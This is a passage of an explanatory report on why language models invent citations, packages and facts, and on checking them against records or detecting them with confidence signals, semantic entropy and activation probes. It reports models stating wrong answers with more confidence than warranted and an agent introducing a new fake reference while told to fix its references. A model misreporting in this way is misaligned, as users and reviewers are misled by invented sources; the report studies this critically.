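Three of the four models learned to decline, but their accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points. The smallest model changed little until it was given a larger share of unanswerable problems. On harder competition problems, accuracy sometimes fell by as much as 10 points.

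The effect also spread to factual questions with no answer, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B declined 94% of these after the new training, compared with 1% after ordinary training. Song and colleagues present this as evidence that the models had learned the limits of their knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so the models might also have begun to decline factual questions they could have answered. Unanswerable questions also differ from questions about niche facts, such as the page on which a real court decision begins. Such a question has an answer, and the question itself doesn't show whether the model knows it.

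### When a familiar name switches off a refusal

Research on models' internal workings gives a more specific explanation for some invented details. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas.

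Researchers found that features associated with declining to answer are active by default. When a question contains a familiar name, other features suppress them, and the model answers. For example, it answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers switched on the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

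The mechanism fails when a model recognises a name but lacks the requested detail. The researchers asked a model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. GPTZero found the same kind of invented reference in conference papers, where real people were credited with work that wasn't theirs.

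*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features responded to familiar names and others to unfamiliar ones, across films, cities, songs and basketball players. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names made the model decline questions it could answer, and strengthening those for familiar names made it invent facts about things that did not exist. The researchers identified these features in the base model, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have used a distinction that the model had already learned.

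This could explain why the models in Fan and colleagues' short-question test often gave wrong answers about obscure real artworks and papers but more often declined questions about nonexistent ones. A real name may be just familiar enough to keep the model from declining. An invented package name built from familiar parts, such as *dotenv-vault-lite*, might do the same.

No one has tested either of those applications, and the original evidence comes from only two model families and mostly concerns single facts about named people or works. Lindsey and colleagues report that their tracing method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Questions about statute sections and voltage ratings may not involve recognising a name, so the mechanism might play little part in those errors.

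### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says they should express uncertainty when it could affect what the user does, and consider what might happen if the user relies on a wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a similar document published in January 2026, says the model should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

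Neither document sets a numerical threshold. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, call the Model Spec's ranking vague because it places a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying by how much. A model should guess at almost any chance of success if a wrong answer is only slightly worse than none, but hardly ever if it is a thousand times worse. Both policies fit the ranking, so it is hard to tell whether a model complies.

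Kalai and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report Anthropic released with the model in 2026, which includes a "net score" that subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Under this score, guessing raises the expected result when the model is more than 50% confident. That threshold is right for the casual question but far too low for the court filing, which would need a penalty of 19 points. Kalai and colleagues consider the net score better than plain accuracy but not suitable for every use.

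The available evidence suggests that the models partly comply. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of SimpleQA questions without being told how errors would count, compared with 3% for o4-mini, so OpenAI has evidently made at least one model more willing to admit ignorance. But GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored below zero when the stated threshold was 75% or 90%. Claude Fable 5.1, which is newer than the constitution, guessed wrongly more often than it declined on *AA-Omniscience*. That result is hard to reconcile with a rule against conveying too much confidence, although the benchmark counts a wrong answer as wrong even if the model hedged it.

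### Objections to the incentive account

Benchmarks don't train a model, so a flawed scoring rule can't directly cause it to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the effect is indirect, because developers use the scores to choose data, training methods and which version to release. This is plausible, but their experiment shows only that a safeguard would look bad if models were judged on accuracy, not that any company rejected one for that reason. Song and colleagues provide better evidence of a direct effect, because when they changed the reward used in training, the models' behaviour changed too.

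GPT-5-mini poses a difficulty for the theory because it guesses less than its predecessor, even though OpenAI released it while most leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models. Accuracy scores evidently don't prevent developers from reducing guesses, though they can make a more careful model look worse. It is unknown how much faster progress would be under different scoring.

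Kalai and colleagues argue that learning more facts will not eliminate the problem, because some questions will always be unanswerable, however capable the model. A model will therefore still need to decline sometimes. This argument is weaker for most legal citations, because the answer is on record and a model with access to the right database could look it up. It applies better to a request for a precedent that does not exist, such as one holding that absorbing sunlight is theft.

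Stated thresholds also have a practical problem, as Kalai and colleagues concede, because users hardly ever say how confident a model should be before it answers. A test could instead leave the threshold unstated and penalise errors according to the situation, but someone would then have to decide how much worse an invented elevator capacity is than an invented acronym, and lawyers, engineers and patients would probably disagree.

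The failures that Wang and colleagues and Moon found make it unclear whether stating a threshold helps. Kalai and colleagues propose it as a way of scoring models, so poor results today could give developers something to improve. Moon tried to train the behaviour into a 7-billion-parameter model. After training with thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at a threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. Training with four thresholds mostly fixed this. But when Moon added a line asking for a short reply, the model went back to answering 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%. Moon's results come from one small model, so they don't establish what a large developer could achieve, but they show that a model can learn to decline in one setting and stop declining when the wording changes.

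A model that followed every threshold exactly would still state the false claims it was sure of. Some of the models that Spracklen and colleagues tested gave the same invented package name in every run. If a model is 99% confident in such a name, it will recommend the package at a threshold of 95%, so raising the penalty for errors from 9 points to 19 would not stop it.

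## Which checks against outside records work in each field?

To catch an invented detail that a model produces with high confidence, someone has to compare it with a record the model did not write, such as a package registry, a court database or an index of published papers. But a match may show only that the item exists. The table lists four things a check can establish.

| What the check establishes | Law | Software | Science | How to settle it |
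|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item exists | A decision has this citation | The registry lists this package | A database lists this title | Lookup |
| Its details match | The names, year and quoted words are right | The function accepts these inputs | The authors and identifier are right | Lookup and comparison |
| It supports the claim | The court held what the brief says | The code does what the user asked | The study found what the text says | Reading, or testing for code |
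| It is current | No later decision has overruled it | This version has no known security flaw | Nobody has retracted it | Lookup, then often reading |

An answer can fail just one of these four checks and pass the rest. Lexis+ AI's answer about the "undue burden" test failed only because the law had changed, and an answer that cites *Miranda* for same-sex marriage fails only because the case doesn't support the claim.

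Even the person named in a reference may not know at once whether it is real. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill describe how Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who looks for fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference, although its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

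### How RefChecker examines a reference

RefChecker, an open-source program, extracts a paper's bibliography, usually with a language model. It then looks up each reference in five scholarly databases and compares the title, authors, year, venue and identifiers, according to Russinovich's documentation, *RefChecker*.

The check flags a reference for closer inspection if none of the databases contains it, if the DOI leads to a different paper, or if a link is broken. It also flags a reference that lists at least three authors if fewer than 60% of them match. It doesn't flag a reference just because the year is off by one or the same conference appears under a different name.

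A language model then searches the web for each selected reference. It has to find a page devoted to the work itself, because authors copy references from one another, so an invented paper can appear in several reference lists. If the model finds such a page, RefChecker compares the reference with the title, authors and year given there, and clears it only if they match. Without this comparison, the model could approve a reference because it had found a similar paper. The program then rates the reference as a likely, uncertain or unlikely hallucination.

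In one example from RefChecker's documentation, a reference credits two people with a 2019 conference paper on pruning neural networks. The search doesn't find the paper, and the conference proceedings don't contain it, so RefChecker rates the reference a likely hallucination. Another reference credits a famous paper on image recognition to Jian He instead of Kaiming He but has the other three authors right. RefChecker reports the wrong name as an error and rates the reference an unlikely hallucination.

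Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, ran the program on the final versions of papers accepted by the AI conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and by USENIX Security, a major security conference. They counted a reference as a likely hallucination only if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong. They ignored wrong years and venues, small variations in names, and preprints that had since appeared in a journal or conference.

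Usually fewer than 1% of references failed by this definition. But papers have long reference lists, and in 2025 roughly one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers contained at least two likely hallucinations. Some papers had five or more, and likely hallucinations also appeared in award-winning papers. In one scan of a whole conference, the check cost about $0.04 per paper. At that price a conference could check 5,000 papers for about $200, though people would still have to review the flagged references.

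One in twenty is much higher than the rates earlier audits found. Fortune (2026) reports that NeurIPS 2025 accepted 24.52% of main-track submissions and that each accepted paper was chosen over about 15,000 others, which implies nearly 5,000 accepted papers. One in twenty would be about 240 papers, but GPTZero had named 53. In the hand-checked audit of eight AI and security conferences, 1.61% of the 2025 papers had at least one invalid reference.

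The earlier audits may have missed many false references, but RefChecker may also have flagged some real references as likely hallucinations. Counting only papers with at least two flagged references reduces the effect of isolated false alarms, but not of those that occur together, for example when the software misreads the layout of an entire bibliography.

### False alarms and references that no database lists

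Badalova and Mayr tested RefChecker and four other tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, including nonexistent works, wrong authors and wrong DOIs.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
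| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference, but it flagged half of the sound ones. The conference audit ignored the small differences that cause many warnings, so this result doesn't mean that half of the audit's likely hallucinations are real papers. For *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), an experiment on Claude, RefChecker gave 19 warnings about 26 references. All 19 came from differences between a preprint and its published version, or between two names for the same venue.

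Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, break down false alarms by cause. They ran their own tool, Hallucinator, on the 50 NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had reported invented references, then checked the results by hand. Hallucinator flagged 172 of 2,649 references. Of those 172, 107 were hallucinations and 65 were false alarms.

Of the false alarms, 32 came from misreading the PDF, for instance by treating the journal's name as part of the title. Another 23 came from author lists. Either a database had no authors on record, or the reference named a book's editor or a company instead of the people who wrote the text. The other ten were real items missing from the databases, such as datasets and some old papers.

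Informal sources such as technical reports are particularly hard to check because many are in no scholarly database. Papers from some publishers in law and the social sciences are missing too. A sample of RefChecker's output lists "Llama guard (M. A. Research, 2024)" as unverified and then as a likely hallucination. Llama Guard is a real safety model from Meta, and "M. A. Research" is probably Meta AI Research misread as a person's name.

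False alarms matter more in ordinary papers, where few references are invented. Hallucinator wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the real references in the NeurIPS papers. Suppose a conference receives papers with 10,000 references, 50 of them invented. Even if the tool caught all 50, it would also flag more than 250 real ones, so about five out of six warnings would be false. Organisers who rejected papers on the warning alone would mostly reject papers whose references exist. The error rate also depends heavily on the documents, since the same tool flagged 39% of the sound references in Badalova and Mayr's test.

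*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) proposes a rule for separating these errors from inventions. An unmatched reference counts as a broken link if its DOI leads nowhere. Otherwise it counts as a parsing error if its best match in the databases scores at least 25%, and as a "ghost" if it scores lower. But a real report missing from the databases would also count as a ghost, and an invented reference made from real parts, like many of those Ansari classified, could score well above 25% and pass as a parsing error.

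### How software checks a legal citation

A reporter citation such as 576 U.S. 644 gives the volume, series of law reports and page where a decision begins, so software can use it to find the decision. The software must then compare that decision's name, court and year with those in the brief, because an invented case can have a real citation. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked an invented case to the real one with the same citation.

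To check a quotation, the software searches the opinion for the quoted words, allowing for the ellipses and brackets that lawyers use to mark their changes. If the words aren't there, the quotation is wrong. A quotation that matches may still be misleading, because the words could come from a dissent or from the court's summary of an argument it rejected.

Lawyers need a citator, such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, to check whether a case is still good law. A citator lists the later decisions that cite the case and indicates whether they followed, distinguished or overruled it. A warning may concern only one of several points in an opinion, so the lawyer has to read the later decision to see whether it affects the relevant point. Even a case without a warning may no longer be good law, since a court can abandon a rule without naming every case that applied it. The two citators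 also differ in coverage. In June 2026, Shepard's listed 289 decisions that cited *Mata v. Avianca*, and KeyCite listed 265.

Lexis plans to label invented authorities in court opinions as a fictional citation, a fictional name attached to a real citation, a fictional quotation or a fictional holding. Software can find the false citations, names and quotations by comparing text, but someone has to read the case to recognise a fictional holding. In his entry for *Mata*, Charlotin counts ten instances of invented case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law, so even a perfect text comparison could have missed as many as seven of the 18 errors.

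Charlotin has also built an automated checker called PelAIkan and attaches examples of its reports to entries in his database. Courts had already found problems in those filings, so the examples can't show how many false citations the checker would miss, or how many real ones it would flag, in ordinary work. Measuring those rates would require a set of filings with known errors, like Badalova and Mayr's set of references. Magesh and colleagues measured error rates for Lexis and Westlaw, but only for products that write answers, not ones that check a finished brief.

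### Checking packages, functions and versions

Looking up a package in npm or PyPI is a quick, nearly free way to settle whether a model made it up. The check stops working once someone registers the invented name, as Charlie Eriksen did with *react-codeshift*, because the lookup then finds a package.

A package's registration date helps somewhat. If the package first appeared after a model's training data ended, the model probably did not learn about it in training, so a match may be a coincidence or a trap. But a model with web search can recommend a new package, and an attacker could have registered a name years ago. A company can instead allow only packages its staff have reviewed, and store a digital fingerprint of each approved version so that nobody can change the contents unnoticed. This takes more work, but it tests whether a package is trustworthy as well as whether it exists.

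A compiler, which translates source code into a program, can check the functions inside a package, which a registry doesn't list. In a language such as Rust, the compiler compares each function call with the installed library and reports an error if the function doesn't exist or the inputs have the wrong type. An AI assistant wrote nearly all of Hallucinator's code, and Stringhini and Blackburn moved the tool from Python to Rust partly because Rust code with this kind of mistake won't compile. In Python, a call to the invented *pandas* function *read_jsonl* normally causes an error only when the program reaches that line, so a test that skips the line will miss it.

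Code that compiles may still do the wrong thing. Stringhini and Blackburn needed several days, mostly spent supervising the assistant, to get it to limit how fast the tool queried each database. They had written this feature many times themselves. Programmers detect such errors by running the code on examples with known results. But if the same model writes both the code and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both.

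Documentation can show whether a function takes certain inputs, but only if it describes the installed version. If version 3 of a library dropped a function, the version 2 manual will still list it, so a call that no longer works will look valid. The checker should therefore find the exact version in the project's lock file, which lists every version the project installs, and consult the matching manual. Consulting the wrong entry in the documentation can do harm, as irrelevant documents did in Jain and colleagues' test.

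The correct value in a data sheet or building code depends on the part number, revision or edition. An engineer has to check a stated value against the data sheet for that exact part, or measure how the part behaves.

### When an invention gets into the record

Court databases and scholarly indexes can also contain fabricated material. When Judge Castel penalised the lawyers in *Mata*, he attached a copy of the fake *Varghese* opinion to his own. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text of the fake opinion and turned its citations into links, which led to other fake cases. Within days both companies had replaced the text with an image of the opinion. By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision about the danger of hallucinated cases.

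Stringhini and Blackburn found that some invented references have their own entries on Google Scholar because AI-generated papers on arXiv cite them. These entries seem to have no PDFs, which is a useful warning sign, but some real older papers are also listed without PDFs. RefChecker's requirement for a dedicated page would exclude most of the invented entries but raise more false alarms about older papers.

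### Why retrieval removes invented sources but not unsupported claims

When a search returns a real paper, the model can copy the title, authors and link from the record instead of recalling them, which makes an invented source much less likely. But the model still writes the claim itself, and the search doesn't check whether the paper supports it. This would explain why search reduced GPT-5.2's reference failures on Fan and colleagues' research questions far more than its misuse of real sources.

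This can get worse when authors write a claim first and then ask a model for a reference to back it up, a practice Stringhini and Blackburn describe. If no study has found what the authors claim, a model without search is likely to invent one. A model with search can instead return the closest real study, which may have measured something else. That reference will pass every lookup even if it doesn't support the claim.

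Replacing an invented reference has the same weakness, because the sentence it was meant to support stays in the paper. An author could run Hallucinator before submission and replace whatever it flags. Stringhini and Blackburn accept this risk because a real source at least gives readers something to compare the claim with. They plan to work next on checking claims against sources, and expect careful use of AI can help.

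Asking an AI agent to check its references is also less reliable than looking them up. Stringhini and Blackburn had two agents each write a survey of research on abuse in social networks, then told them to correct any nonexistent references. Claude Opus 4.5 reduced its hallucinated references from three to one. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 corrected one of its six but introduced another, so it still had six. With only one paper from each agent, the test is weak evidence of which is better, but a separate program would have caught new errors introduced during revision.

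### Rules that make people check

In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court changed the state's court rules to require anyone who submits a filing to verify that its legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. American lawyers, including those in *Mata*, already had a general duty to check the law they rely on. The new rule makes that duty more specific, but the quoted words don't clearly require anyone to confirm that a cited case supports the argument.

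The fall in recorded court cases during 2026 is weak evidence that such rules work, because it began before Florida's change and covers many countries. A better test would be to look up every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after the change.

Scientific conferences can enforce their rules more directly, because they can reject a paper before anyone reviews it. Stringhini and Blackburn report the following rejections and findings for security and social computing conferences.

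| Conference | Submissions | Papers with invented references | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026, first cycle | 1,181 | 21 | 1.8% |
| ACSAC 2025 | 408 | 8 | 2.0% |
| ICWSM 2026, January cycle | 298 | 11 | 3.7% |

One of the ICWSM references was so convincing that the conference chair it named had to check their own publications to confirm it was false.

At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, reviewers found many invented references, and the organisers rejected those submissions (ACL, 2026). A final check of accepted papers then turned up more than 100 others. Software flagged the references, senior committee members confirmed that they did not exist, and the chairs rejected the papers, although some authors may already have made travel plans. ACL's executive later decided that the authors would have to resubmit through the normal process.

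EMNLP, another major language conference, plans to check every reference in every 2026 submission. GPTZero, which supplies the software, says senior committee members will verify whatever the software flags. EMNLP may reject a paper with even one unverifiable reference, and the paper's authors may be unable to submit to the 2026 and 2027 conferences.

These checks keep some invented references out of the proceedings, but the numbers don't show whether the threat of rejection makes authors more careful. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) provides a possible baseline: it found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three language conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025. It examined published papers, so a fair comparison would have to use the published papers from EMNLP 2026, not the submissions.

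Any estimate of the effect of sanctions also has to account for a rising trend in invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. If sanctions slowed such a rise without reversing it, the count would still go up and the sanctions would look useless.

The evidence that publicity leads to corrections is clearer. By the time Stringhini and Blackburn checked the NeurIPS papers, authors had already corrected 26 of the 100 references that GPTZero had reported. Medical publishers had done almost nothing about the papers in the *Lancet* audit. The Decoder reports that the auditors want publishers to check references automatically before peer review and to screen papers they have already published. They also want article databases to record integrity information, and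 research integrity databases to add a category for fabricated references.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In May 2026 arXiv, which publishes papers before peer review, announced that it would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a model's output. According to 404 Media, such evidence includes hallucinated references and chatbot remarks left in the text. This standard of proof should protect authors when parsing errors or missing records mislead automatic tools.

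arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this was a matter of enforcing existing policy. arXiv uses an algorithm to find suspect papers and also accepts complaints from readers. It usually holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to the submission. After the ban, an author may have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times, before the restrictions end.

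Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on so many papers. Sigurðsson says detection tools are available, but testing and deploying them takes a lot of work, and they soon become outdated as AI tools and authors' habits change.

Submissions to arXiv have continued to grow, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Gault (2026). In October, arXiv limited each researcher to two submissions a month and three under consideration at once, because a small share of authors were taking up much of the volunteer moderators' time with low-quality papers. The growth doesn't show that the ban failed, since a paper can be weak without containing an invented reference. To measure the ban's effect, arXiv could run the same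 reference checker on random samples of submissions from before and after May 2026, including the papers it rejected.

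## Can a model's own uncertainty flag what it has invented?

A lookup can show that a case or package does not exist only if there is a record that software can search. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in the model itself. They prompt it to rate its confidence, compare its answers when the same question is repeated, or measure its internal activity as it generates text. Any of these methods could flag a single name or number as possibly invented without a search.

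Most of the studies score a method by its AUC (area under the curve), the measure Cacioli used to compare confidence across subjects. Here it measures how reliably a method rates false items as riskier than true ones. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest signal to obtain is a confidence figure that the model outputs with its answer. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues collected these figures from 15 leading models and graded them with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, so a wrong answer scores 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that answers at random but with calibrated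 confidence.

Small models are even worse at stating how confident they should be. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The probabilities they assign to their tokens separate right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does.

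Models therefore seem to contain more information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction in a model's internal activity tracks whether its answer is right, and another tracks the confidence it states. The two directions were nearly at right angles (cosine similarity below 0.04), which means they were almost unrelated. Using the first direction to adjust the stated confidence substantially reduced calibration error in every model tested.

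Training a model to state better confidence figures is hard because reinforcement learning can reward only the figures the model produces during training. If a model nearly always says 95%, it hardly ever tries 40%, so it can't learn when 40% would have been better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem in reasoning models and proposes using example answers to change their habitual figures before reinforcement learning.

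Self-assessment also works less well on longer text. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, asked two Llama models whether sentences they had written contained a hallucination. The AUC was between 0.81 and 0.89 for short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long answers, which are closer to a legal memo or a literature review.

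### Comparing repeated answers

If a model is guessing, its guess may change when someone asks again. The best-known method based on this idea is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They sampled ten answers to each question and used another language model to group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. They then calculated how widely the answers were spread:

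semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × ln P(group)

In the simplest version, P(group) is the share of answers in the group. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If eight agree and the other two share a different meaning, it is 0.50. If all ten differ, it is 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

For example, the researchers asked Llama 2 what the protein STARD10 does. One answer was that it inhibits a growth pathway, another that it shapes the cell's skeleton, and a third that it regulates the exchange of genetic material. The protein actually transfers lipids. The answers had high entropy, so the method correctly flagged the question.

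Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.691. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.687 and did worse when the test questions came from a different set from the training questions.

Semantic entropy needs no training examples, so it doesn't have to be refitted for each new field. The tests covered trivia, general knowledge, school mathematics and life sciences, but not law or code. The nearest legal evidence comes from Dahl and colleagues, who used a similar measure and found GPT-4 far too confident about who had written a court opinion.

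*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that semantic entropy is also high when a question has several valid answers. If a lawyer asks a model ten times for a case on hearsay and gets ten different real cases, the entropy is 2.30 although the model has invented nothing. The method works much better for a question with one right answer, such as the year of a particular decision.

Long answers cause a similar problem because two of them nearly always differ somewhere. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) notes that the simple version can then give every question the same value. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by splitting a long answer into claims, writing questions that each claim would answer, and asking the model each question three more times. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this worked better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

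Obeso and colleagues used a different adaptation, stopping a long answer just before each name or number and sampling ten continuations. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC was 0.71 on general questions and 0.60 on medical ones. Some of this weakness may come from the adaptation, since continuations can differ simply because they contain different true facts.

### Asking who wrote a paper

A model can also be inconsistent about the details of something it has invented. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) used this inconsistency to detect invented references. The researchers asked a model for the titles of papers and books, then asked it in three separate sessions who had written each one. The same model then estimated how much the three lists of authors overlapped. Little overlap suggested that the title was invented.

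They tested 1,000 titles from each model, covering 200 topics in computer science, and searched the web for each exact title to decide whether it was real. GPT-4 had invented 47% of its titles. The questions about authors identified the invented titles with an AUC of 0.878, about the same as asking GPT-4 ten times whether the title existed (0.887). Combining both kinds of question worked best. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about authors worked better than asking directly, but neither method worked well for the smallest Llama 2 model.

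The models Xu and colleagues tested did worse than chance at a similar task, but those models judged references from published papers. Agrawal and colleagues instead had each model judge titles it had just produced.

The method fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and all three times it was asked who wrote it, it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*.

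A model's uncertainty can also flag real papers whose author names the model can't reproduce. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, checked 108,000 references from nine open models and found that author names were wrong more often than any other detail. When asked for five references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B got the title right in 46% of them but the author names in only 16%.

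Agrawal and colleagues tested only computer science. A legal version of their test could be to ask the model which judge wrote an opinion. But GPT-4 tended to name the same few famous justices, so its answers might agree with each other even when the Supreme Court opinion is invented.

A classifier that reads only the text of a reference, without querying the model, may do about as well. Naser's classifier had an AUC of 0.876, and 0.834 on references from models it had not seen in training. One clue was that hallucinated references listed fewer authors. The two studies used different references and different definitions, so the similar scores don't show that the methods are equally good.

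### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing each token. To build one, Obeso and colleagues first had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each item and labelled it as supported or not. Finally, they trained the probe to predict the labels:

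risk = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. An item's risk is the highest value for any of its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. The probe runs while the model writes and adds almost no computation. A stronger version also trains small additions to the model, which can change what the model writes.

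The stronger version of the probe, tested on Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUC of 0.90 on general questions and 0.91 on a separate set of medical ones. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported items, it caught about 72% of the hallucinated items on general questions and 71% on medical ones.

The medical questions were new to the probe, but its training prompts had already covered medicine, along with law and several other fields. The result therefore shows that the probe works on new questions, not that it transfers to an unfamiliar field. There is no separate score for law and no test on code. The 500 prompts about court cases used only landmark decisions, because the models often refused to discuss less famous ones. This left out the little-known cases on which errors are most common.

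The labels were imperfect too. In a test with errors planted in text based on Wikipedia, the labelling system caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Because the probe targets invented items, it can also miss a false claim that connects two real ones, such as a real case cited for something the court never held.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested transfer more directly. They trained classifiers on the activity of individual neurons in five small models, using one of six fields at a time, and tested each classifier on all six. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test within references, training a probe on one detail, such as the title, and testing it on the others. The table compares the AUCs.

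| What the probe learned from | Same kind of material | Other material |
|---|---|---|
| A mixture of long answers and trivia | 0.90 | 0.91 (medicine), 0.88 (mathematics) |
| One of six fields, including law and code | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| One detail of a reference | 0.81–0.92 | 0.46–0.59 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that each field has its own hallucination neurons. That may be too strong, because they also tested each field with a different task: identifying a case's holding for law, classifying a sentence's tone for finance, and spotting security flaws for code. The change of task could have caused much of the drop when classifiers were transferred between fields. The study also measured wrong answers on a benchmark rather than inventions. Within their own fields, the classifiers averaged 0.80 for law but only 0.59 for code, so the coding signal was weak even before transfer.

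Chen and colleagues found that a probe that recognised wrong titles was nearly useless for wrong authors. This result is harder to explain in this way, since all their probes read computer science references in the same format. Training on a mixture of details, as Obeso and colleagues did, seems safer than training on one kind.

Probes transfer better between models. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe built on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUC on text generated by another. A company could therefore use an open model to monitor the output of a commercial one whose activations it can't read. However, every probe did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model has stored too few facts for its probe to distinguish true but obscure details from invented ones. This could be a serious weakness when monitoring today's strongest models.

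### Errors that the model repeats

All the methods based on disagreement miss an invented detail if the model gives it every time. The answers form one group, the entropy is zero, and the detail looks as safe as a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to errors that change from one answer to the next.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They asked models trivia and school science questions, drew 15 further answers to each, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 agreed with it. The table gives the range of AUCs across four models and two sets of questions.

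| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here because the researchers selected errors on which the answers agreed. It often scored below 0.5 because some correct answers varied, which made them look riskier than the repeated errors. The other methods' results are more informative. Probes lost some accuracy but still worked, so a repeated error can leave traces in a model's activations that don't show in its answers.

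A second model helped because models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. A second model might also help flag invented software packages, since most of the invented names in Spracklen and colleagues' study came from only one model. It would not help with the names that all of Churilov's models invented.

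In Tan and colleagues' tests, larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many that repeated, or slightly more. If this continues in newer models, methods based on disagreement will catch a shrinking share of errors.

### Why the same flag means different things in different fields

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 90% of invented references and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. The table shows its results for 1,000 references when 5% are invented and when 40% are.

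| | 5% invented | 40% invented |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references flagged | 45 | 360 |
| Real references flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Total flags | 140 | 420 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 86% |
| Invented references not flagged | 5 | 40 |
| Share of unflagged references that are invented | 0.6% | 6.9% |

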